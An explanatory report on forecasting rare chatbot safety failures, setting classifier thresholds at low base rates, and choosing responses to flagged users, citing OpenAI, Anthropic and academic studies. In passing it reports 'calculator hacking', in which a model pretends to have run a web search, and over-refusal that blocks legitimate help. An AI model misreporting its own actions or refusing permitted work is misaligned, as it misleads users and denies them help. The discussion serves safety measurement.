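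A much simpler forecast is that the rate in each category will stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It won in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. The best argument for the simulation is that a forecast of no change can never predict an increase.

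In all three categories closest to mental health, the old rate was the better forecast. Part of this could be chance. OpenAI had about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations to replay, so a forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 for reinforcing delusions would come from roughly six failures. That count is compatible with a true rate from 1.1 to 6.5, which includes the observed 5.2. But chance can't explain the error for emotional reliance, where the forecast was 10.6 and the observed rate was 32.1. That forecast would come from about 21 failures, which give a range of 6.5 to 16. In a hundred million replies, the observed rate means 32,100 failures instead of the 10,600 forecast.

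The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the software that generated the replies was the cause, and have since fixed that problem. Until new forecasts confirm the improvement, developers should allow for errors of tenfold or more.

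The final GPT-5.4 forecasts also came after the release. OpenAI registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin.

The forecast and the outcome also depend on the same grader. If the grader misses half of the replies that reinforce delusions, it will probably do so in both measurements, so the two rates can match even though both are far too low.

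### The detection floor

The rarest failure a simulation can detect depends on the size of the sample. For known kinds of failure, OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000 messages, a failure that rare has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

The limit for discovering a new kind of failure is higher, because an auditor needs several examples to recognize a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure and a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The floor is then the rate at which

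P(fewer than 10 appearances in N replies) = 0.5%

For the roughly 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations they audited after release, this calculation gives a floor of 0.00286%, the rate at which a failure would be expected to appear about 20 times. At a hundred million replies a day, a new failure just below this floor would occur about 2,800 times a day. With only the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations available before release, the floor rises to 0.01%, or 10,000 failures a day.

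The audit's ability to notice new failures is also largely untested. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehavior the researchers knew of in this period. Their audit would have found it before release, but the behavior was fairly common.

### A version for outsiders

Regulators and academics can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

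*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) included more models and found an average error of about threefold. The error was 3.6-fold for deceptive and similar behavior, such as inventing facts. It rose to 4.0-fold when the grader couldn't read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. About 95% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of eleven.

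This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to compare similar models. The real rate of unsafe self-harm replies varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across four GPT-5 models, which a threefold error could easily hide. WildChat is also a poor match for the conversations of most concern here. About two thirds of the sample had only one or two user messages, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that chats people volunteer to share may not represent more sensitive uses. They could measure these errors only because they work at OpenAI and had the private data. An outsider would not know how large the error was for another company's models.

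### Extrapolating beyond the sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes extrapolating from near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in any test sample of practical size. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a prompt that gets a safe reply once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It complied with 1.6% of them in a single attempt, but when each was tried 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%.

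Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability, p. Every prompt has one, even if no test has produced a failure, so a developer can study how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record, describes such growth. The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

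Write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share is often close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 is above 0.56%, one in 100,000 above 2.1%, and one in a million above 5.4%.

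To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that Claude models would give a particular harmful answer to each prompt. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The forecast was too low 34% of the time.

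Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose probability of failure exceeds a given level, which is closer to a failure rate than the highest probability is. Their average error was six- to sevenfold. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply. Forecasts made from 1,000 prompts had an average error of about twentyfold.

In all these tests, the small sample and the large one came from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model did worst. They used 44 prompts, far fewer than Jones and colleagues. In a separate analysis of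 a similar score, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average and those from 25,000 were too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain how such underestimates can happen. If an especially dangerous kind of prompt makes up 0.3% of traffic, a sample of 44 has an 88% chance of containing none, and a line fitted to the other prompts may not apply to it. A larger sample has the same problem with rarer kinds of prompt.

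Estimates of how quickly the risk falls off among the most extreme cases are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared a model with a slightly altered copy of itself. On 2,000 prompts, the risk seemed to fall off at very different rates in the two models, and the data passed a standard check of fit. On 30,000 prompts, the difference was about a thirtieth as large.

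Other recent methods make failures more common during testing and then correct for it. Angell and colleagues alter a model to make it less safe, sample k replies from the altered version and give each harmful reply a weight:

p ≈ (1/k) × sum over harmful replies of [P(reply from original model) / P(reply from altered model)]

With this technique, called importance sampling, they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. But each estimate applies only to one wording of one prompt. When they reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million to 28%. To turn such estimates into a rate, a developer still needs a representative sample of what users write.

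*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates testing on the inputs most likely to cause errors and estimates error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate, but it measures errors on benchmark tasks, not in conversations with users. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive replies to artificially generated prompts. They state that their results do not estimate how common such replies will be in use.

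Extrapolation can help a developer decide which rare failures to investigate before release. Its estimates can be off by a factor of ten or more, so it can't support a claim that a failure will occur in fewer than one conversation in a million.

### Long conversations

Deployment simulation replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can miss failures that develop over many replies. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbors are spying on him, and a new model is slightly more willing to agree than the old one. Over forty exchanges with the new model, he might become certain. In the simulation, the old model wrote the first 39 replies and kept questioning his suspicion, so the new model's single reply goes to someone much less convinced.

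The grader also judges only that last reply, so it can miss harm that builds up through replies that each seem acceptable. OpenAI has updated ChatGPT to recognize signs of harmful intent that emerge gradually, within a conversation and across several.

Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. They also had GPT-5.4 continue both its own earlier conversations and those of GPT-5.2, and the rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about single bad replies from two similar models. It is weaker evidence about gradual harm, which a grader that scores one reply at a time may miss in either set of conversations, or about a new model that behaves very differently from the last one.

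Standard reliability formulas don't solve the problem either. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes long-context use because its formulas assume that failures are independent. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to whole conversations, but this requires a language model to simulate the user's response to each reply, so the forecast would depend on how realistically that model can play a person in a manic episode.

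A limited release avoids the need for simulated users. Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests as a source of representative prompts. Such tests can also provide whole conversations in which the new model wrote every reply. One percent of a hundred million daily conversations is a million a day, enough to measure fairly rare failures quickly. But the people in the test are exposed to those failures, and harm that takes weeks to develop won't appear in the first few days.

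## Setting a classifier's threshold when true cases are rare

A developer can estimate a rate from a sample, but to show someone a helpline or alert a reviewer, it has to identify that person's conversation. A classifier scores each conversation, and the developer flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. When true cases are rare, even with an excellent classifier, most of the conversations flagged are false alarms at any threshold low enough to catch most of the true cases.

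### Precision and the base rate

If p is the base rate, correct flags make up sensitivity × p of all conversations, and mistaken flags make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a true case into the probability of a true case given a flag. The table shows the results for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity that scans 100 million conversations a day.

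| Base rate | True cases a day | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all conversations are harmless in every row. Precision falls because fewer of the flagged conversations are true cases.

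At a base rate of 0.01%, the classifier catches 9,000 cases a day, misses 1,000 and raises about 100,000 false alarms. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take about 9,100 hours, or more than 1,100 reviewers working eight hours each. A higher threshold would reduce the work but miss more true cases. OpenAI wrote of its own estimates, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

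Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of true cases to harmless conversations:

odds among flagged conversations = odds among all conversations × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

This classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is a true case by 0.9/0.001, or 900. That turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 11. For half the flags to be correct, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000, which at 90% sensitivity requires a false positive rate of about 0.009%.

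When true cases are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching extra cases does. Halving the number of missed cases raises precision from 8.3% to 8.7%, while halving the false positive rate raises it to 15%. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of language models that check scientific citations, two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, but they flagged so many good ones that less than 3% of their flags would be correct if 2% of citations were bad. GPT-5.1 caught fewer bad citations and raised fewer false alarms, but its precision would still be only 4%.

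Psychologists wrote about this problem in the 1950s. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting infrequent events. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made most tests difficult or impossible to judge by this standard.

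Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that detects break-ins to computer systems. The paper imagines a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

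Axelsson also argued that frequent false alarms would lead the person on duty to ignore every alarm. Research suggested that most operators of power stations and factories would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. At 8% precision, a reviewer of chatbot conversations would see eleven false alarms for every true case. If the reviewer starts dismissing flags without reading them properly, the system as a whole misses more cases than the classifier's sensitivity implies.

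Aviation has had the same problem. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, report that the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Buyers of cockpit warning systems still commonly required a high detection rate without setting a limit on false alarms.

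### Different thresholds for different actions

The right threshold depends on what the developer will do with a flag. Suppose a conversation has probability q of being a true case. If the developer acts, the expected cost is (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is q × cost of a miss. Acting is better when

q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

which rearranges to

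q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The developer should act on any probability above 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but only on probabilities above 80% if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

The harm from missing a case is only the harm that acting on it would have prevented, which may be much less than the total. If a helpline link helps one in a hundred of the people in crisis who see it, failing to show it does, on average, a hundredth of the harm of the crisis.

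A helpline link and a call to the police therefore need different thresholds on the same score. Someone writing a novel about suicide can ignore a link, but an unexpected police visit can frighten or endanger a person who was never at risk. The table below divides the day's conversations from the 0.01% example by score. The link is worth showing above 1%, and the police call is justified above 80%. All the numbers are invented.

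| Score | True cases | Harmless conversations | Probability of a true case | Show a link? | Call the police? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 4,000 | 9,800 | 29% | Yes | No |
| Low | 3,000 | 90,000 | 3.2% | Yes | No |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 99.89 million | 0.001% | No | No |

If the developer called the police about every flagged conversation, about 100,000 of the day's calls would concern harmless conversations. Showing the link only for high scores would leave 7,000 more true cases without it.

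The developer has to apply the rule to each group of scores separately. Precision is 8.3% across all flagged conversations but only 3.2% among those with low scores. If an action is worthwhile only when precision is above 5%, a developer who relied on the overall figure would wrongly include the low-scoring conversations.

Swets and colleagues also recommend setting several thresholds on one score when a series of graded actions is available. They give a formula for the best threshold that combines costs with the base rate. If the benefits of correct decisions are set to zero, it becomes

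required likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A score's likelihood ratio is its frequency among true cases divided by its frequency among harmless conversations. At a base rate of 0.01%, the link requires a ratio of about 100 and the police call requires about 40,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, these fall to about 10 and 4,000. A threshold that suits one group of users can therefore be badly wrong for a group with a different base rate.

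Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV tests for screening donated blood, and nobody adjusted them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The estimated infection rate ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with costs held constant, the likelihood ratio required to call a result positive would range from 3,000 for the donors to almost 1 for the clinic visitors.

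Many classifiers report a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but its meaning depends on the data used to calibrate it. If half the conversations in that data were true cases, a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. In traffic where only 0.01% of conversations are true cases, the same score corresponds to odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. A developer that read the 0.9 as a 90% probability might call the police about someone who is almost certainly in no danger.

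### Why accuracy and ROC curves hide the problem

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. At a base rate of 0.01%, the classifier in the first table is 99.90% accurate. A program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, although it finds none of the true cases.

The useless program scores higher because accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and misses. Under the cost rule, equal weights mean acting only when the probability exceeds 50%. Meehl and Rosen also weighted the two errors equally by counting correct decisions, so a classifier can fail their test and still be well worth using to show a helpline link.

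The usual graph of a classifier's performance, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Neither quantity depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same whether true cases make up half the conversations or one in 10,000. The false positive axis runs from 0% to 100%, so nobody can see the difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.001%. If one conversation in 10,000 is a true case and sensitivity is 90%, the first rate gives a precision of 8% and the second gives 90%.

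A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, so it shows how precision falls when true cases are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with 20 items and a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 60%. When the number of true cases falls from ten to five, precision drops from 60% to 33% while accuracy stays at 60%. Random guessing has a precision equal to the base rate, so its curve lies close to zero on real chatbot traffic, where harmful conversations are rare.

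Precision-recall curves can also mislead if the test set contains far more true cases than real traffic does. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well language models recognize manipulation in chatbot replies. Half of their test replies were manipulative. GPT-4.1 had 82% precision and 99% recall on one type of manipulation, in which a chatbot is so cautious that it steers users away from legitimate topics. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 22%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 19% at a base rate of 5%, and less than 0.5% at a base rate of 0.1%.

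The choice of metric can change which model looks better. When the judge didn't know what type of manipulation to look for, GPT-5.4 had a lower average false positive rate than GPT-4.1 (10% vs. 19%) but missed more cases (27% vs. 20%). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly lower, and Srivastav and colleagues took this as evidence that more capable models aren't reliably better at detection. However, they calculated F1 on the balanced test set. At a base rate of 0.1%, these averages imply a precision of about 0.7% for GPT-5.4 and 0.4% for GPT-4.1, so reviewers would spend less time on false positives with GPT-5.4, though neither model would be usable alone.

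A test set made up entirely of difficult material can't show how many alerts a product will generate. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested suicide-risk classifiers on posts from crisis forums and warns against using the results to predict precision or alert volumes on a whole platform. A planned follow-up will add ordinary posts and record each post's chance of selection, so the researchers can weight the results to match real traffic.

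Some researchers summarize a whole precision-recall curve by the area under it. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common claim that this area is better than the area under the ROC curve for comparing classifiers when true cases are rare. It also shows that using the area under the precision-recall curve can favor improvements for groups in which true cases are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that a precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and true cases are rare. These are good objections to ranking classifiers by a single area. Neither area is enough to choose a threshold, because both average over many thresholds that a developer would never use. The developer needs the precision, recall and number of flags at each threshold it is considering, calculated for the base rate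 in its own traffic.

### Screening in two stages

A fast classifier can scan every conversation and pass those it flags to a slower model or a person. Suppose the second stage keeps 90% of the true cases it receives and 1% of the false alarms. It would keep 8,100 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms from the day's 109,000 flags, raising precision from 8% to 89%. It would also drop 900 true cases that the classifier had flagged, so overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%.

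The developer has to measure that 1% on the first stage's false alarms, not on ordinary conversations, because both stages may wrongly flag a realistic suicide scene in a novel for the same reason. If the second stage keeps half of the false alarms, about 50,000 remain and precision is only 14%. If it makes the same errors as the first stage, it removes no false alarms.

Asking the same model again may therefore not help much. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared several ways of using language models' judgments, from a single agent to repeated sampling that adapts to difficult cases. Every valid version missed the same five of 50 posts from a suicide forum. The posts may have been ambiguous, in which case more votes from similar models wouldn't have caught them.

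When a condition is rare, most people who test positive on two good tests may still not have it. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected. An employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test still had only a 13% probability of being infected.

Developers can also combine two safeguards so that either one triggers a response, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. At the mental health app Ash, for example, Stamatis and colleagues found that the chatbot itself had given crisis resources in nearly all the confirmed cases that the safety classifier missed.

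### A two-stage detector on real conversations

Microsoft researchers tested two-stage screening in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. Their detector checks a chatbot's replies for eight behaviors that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships and promising to always agree with the user. It doesn't try to diagnose the user.

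A simple statistical classifier first screens each reply for each behavior, with thresholds chosen to catch at least 90% of known cases in development data. A language model then judges each flagged reply three times, and the detector reports the behavior only if at least two of the judgments find it. On test replies with human labels, the language model alone had 80% precision and 78% recall, while the two stages together had 86% precision and 76% recall.

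The researchers then applied the detectors to real conversations from other studies.

| Conversations | Measure | Simple classifier | Language model | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with delusion-linked behavior, 177 replies | Precision | 66% | 88% | 97% |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | Precision | 38% | Not reported | 76% |
| Larger set from the delusion study, 6,237 replies | Replies flagged | 37.8% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
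| WildChat, 10,066 replies | Replies flagged | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

In the delusion-linked chats, the combination was more precise than either stage alone, so the stages must have made partly different errors. This was not guaranteed, because the researchers trained the simple classifier on labels from the same language-model procedure. The Replika estimates are much less certain because they come from only 100 flagged items.

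These precision figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, because both come from collections in which the behaviors were probably much more common. The researchers reported no precision for WildChat. If the odds of a behavior were a hundred times lower than in the delusion-linked chats and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 97% to about 22%.

The researchers could not estimate recall on any of the real conversations, because people checked only the replies that a detector had flagged, and recall also depends on how many cases the detector missed. A detector with 90 correct flags has a recall of 90% if it missed 10 cases and 9% if it missed 910, and no one can tell which by reading the flagged replies.

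Checking a few hundred unflagged replies would have helped only a little. The two stages flagged about 150 of the WildChat replies. If people had read 300 of the unflagged replies and found no cases, there could still, by the rule of three, have been up to about 100 missed cases. Even if all 150 flags were correct, the researchers could conclude only that recall was at least 60%.

The WildChat results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The two-stage detector flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so it should flag no more replies than the language model alone. However, the detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The language model's output varies between runs, but this seems unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

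The savings are easier to establish. On WildChat, the first stage reduced the number of calls to the language model by 97%, compared with 73% on the test replies, where the behaviors were more common. Two-stage screening therefore saves more money when the behaviors are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic.

### When users or base rates change

A threshold can become wrong even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a safer chatbot halves the true cases in the 0.01% example, from 10,000 a day to 5,000. Precision falls from 8.3% to 4.3%, but the number of flags falls by only 4%, because most flags were false alarms. A manager who watches only the number of flags would hardly notice that true cases had halved.

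The same manager could also mistake a rise in false positives for a rise in true cases. If the false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, perhaps because a new group of users writes differently, the classifier raises 10,000 more flags a day. That is a larger increase than a doubling of true cases would cause. Developers therefore need to keep labeling random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations after they set the threshold.

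A new kind of conversation, such as role-play, can affect a detector. In the Replika conversations, Microsoft's language-model judge flagged 27% of replies for claiming a physical body. About three quarters of those contained stage directions, such as a described hug. The researchers had excluded role-play from their training data, and they could not tell whether the judge was detecting real claims or misclassifying fiction.

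An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the false positive rate was about 23% on posts from forums about depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. Some of these false positives were probably not real errors, because the dataset counted every post from those forums as safe, including ones with worrying content. But if a classifier flags ordinary distress as dangerous, most of its false positives will involve people who are already unwell.

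Suppose 1% of conversations are about depression and contain half of the true cases. The false positive rate is 5% in this group and 0.05% everywhere else, or about 0.1% overall. Sensitivity is 90% in both groups. Precision is then 8.3% in both groups, even though a harmless conversation about depression is a hundred times as likely to be flagged as any other harmless conversation. Comparing precision alone would miss this difference, so developers should also compare false positive rates.

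If the chatbot declines to continue whenever the classifier flags a conversation, each false positive becomes a mistaken refusal. A nurse asking about overdoses or a student writing about suicide then loses legitimate help, which is known as over-refusal. A false positive rate of 0.1% means an average of one mistaken refusal per thousand conversations, but the errors would probably cluster among people who often discuss difficult subjects, and most users would see none. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also warns that suppressing content outright can hide the false positive rate and drive users to less restrictive products.

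Refusing can also harm people who really are in crisis, if they stop talking or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. In the decision rule, the developer has to subtract this harm from the harm of a missed case. If refusals do as much harm to people in crisis as they prevent, they have no net benefit to outweigh the harm of false alarms, and the chatbot shouldn't refuse at any score.

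## Deciding what to do about a flagged person

After a classifier flags someone, the developer can do anything from softening the chatbot's next reply to calling the police. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of the harm they do when the flag is wrong.

| Action | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler or more cautious reply | The chatbot avoids making things worse | The user gets a less useful answer |
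| Helpline link | The user can reach a trained person | The user ignores a banner |
| Human review | A reviewer can choose a suitable response | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Someone close can check in | A relative or friend is alarmed about nothing |
| Account pause or ban | The chatbot stops helping with a violent plan | The user loses the service |
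| Police referral | Police can assess the person and step in | The user may face a police visit, arrest or charges |

### What companies do now

The mildest response is to change what the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to calm conversations with people at risk of self-harm and point them to local help. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced that ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. The main risk for people flagged by mistake is that the chatbot will refuse to help them. In Anthropic's tests with artificial prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research.

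Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for showing its crisis banner. Under its self-harm protocol, the banner appears when a user may be having suicidal thoughts, asks how to help a friend, or writes fiction centered on suicide. By Anthropic's definition, then, showing the banner to a novelist writing about suicide is not a false alarm, and the number of banners shown would be a poor estimate of the number of people at risk.

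Showing a link to crisis resources is such a small step that failing to do it for someone in crisis is hard to justify. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. The institute is part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. Common Sense Media (2026) also assessed Claude and found that it offered crisis resources when testers signaled self-harm and continued to do so when they tried to change the subject.

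Human review is more intrusive and much more expensive. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged conversation, the text around it and the user's behavior over time. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent would take 2,500 full-time reviewers, so a company with fewer can review only some of them.

One way to limit the number is to ask users in advance. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be in serious danger of harming themselves. It works as follows:

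1. The user names a contact, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in, but no details of the chat.

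OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". The user has agreed to that risk, is told first that a notice may be sent, and can remove the contact at any time. These protections make a mistake much less harmful than an unexpected call to a relative. But the feature doesn't help people who never set it up, including those who have no one to name.

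Parents of teenagers can also receive alerts if they link their account to their child's. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts but received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Waiting for a history would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who confides in the chatbot for the first time.

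OpenAI's usual sanction for violence is a ban, which users can appeal. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company also plans to let ChatGPT end chats automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and may pause an account after several such chats. A ban stops the user from getting more help with a plan through that account, but it also ends the company's chance to calm them or notice that the danger is growing.

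OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. The policy gives Anthropic legal permission to disclose but doesn't describe when it actually calls the police. Anthropic has separate procedures for assessing how specific and imminent the risk is when someone reports a user who may be suicidal.

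### Recognizing suicidal talk and predicting an attempt

A classifier that recognizes suicidal talk labels something already in the conversation, so clinicians can check the label by reading the text. A prediction that someone will attempt suicide is about the future, and the conversation may contain little of what will determine whether they do. If a classifier flags 1,000 people who are all thinking about suicide, and two of them attempt it in the following month, its precision is 100% for suicidal thoughts but 0.2% for attempts in that month.

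Psychiatrists have studied how to predict suicidal behaviour for decades, with poor results. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) combined studies in which researchers rated patients' risk with a questionnaire or similar tool and then recorded what happened to them. Of the patients rated high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide (95% interval 3.9% to 7.9%). About 26% harmed themselves, or 16% in the high-quality studies. The review concluded that no "high-risk" classification was clinically useful.

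Many of these patients were in psychiatric wards or had come to a hospital after harming themselves, so they were at much higher risk than the general population. The same tools would have much lower precision among ordinary chatbot users.

Statistical models based on larger datasets have the same problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies covering 64 models and more than 14 million people. Most models classified people well overall, but for most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. The main reason is that suicide is rare. If 20 in 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, and a model flags half of them and 5% of everyone else, only about one in 500 of the people it flags will die by suicide that year.

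Chat logs might allow better predictions than medical records, because people may write about a crisis while it is happening. But a warning from a chat is most useful over the next few hours or days, and an attempt is far less likely in that time than over a year. So even if a company is good at recognizing suicidal talk, that doesn't show it can tell which users will attempt suicide.

Acting on a flag can still be worthwhile when precision is low. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, agreed that existing tools had little clinical value and might sometimes do more harm than good. They argued that researchers should judge such tools by the net benefit of a specific decision, rather than by precision or sensitivity alone. That benefit depends on how well the treatment works and how much it burdens people who didn't need it.

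A helpline link does well by this standard. If OpenAI showed one to all 1.2 million people each week and it prevented one suicide attempt per 100,000 of them, it would prevent 12 attempts a week and do almost no harm to the rest. Many of those who would never have attempted suicide would still be in distress and might benefit from talking to someone.

The benefit of one in 100,000 is an invented figure, and companies should measure the real one. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* tells users that studies consistently show crisis counseling reduces distress. That supports offering a helpline, but a banner's effect also depends on how many people contact the helpline because of it.

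### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

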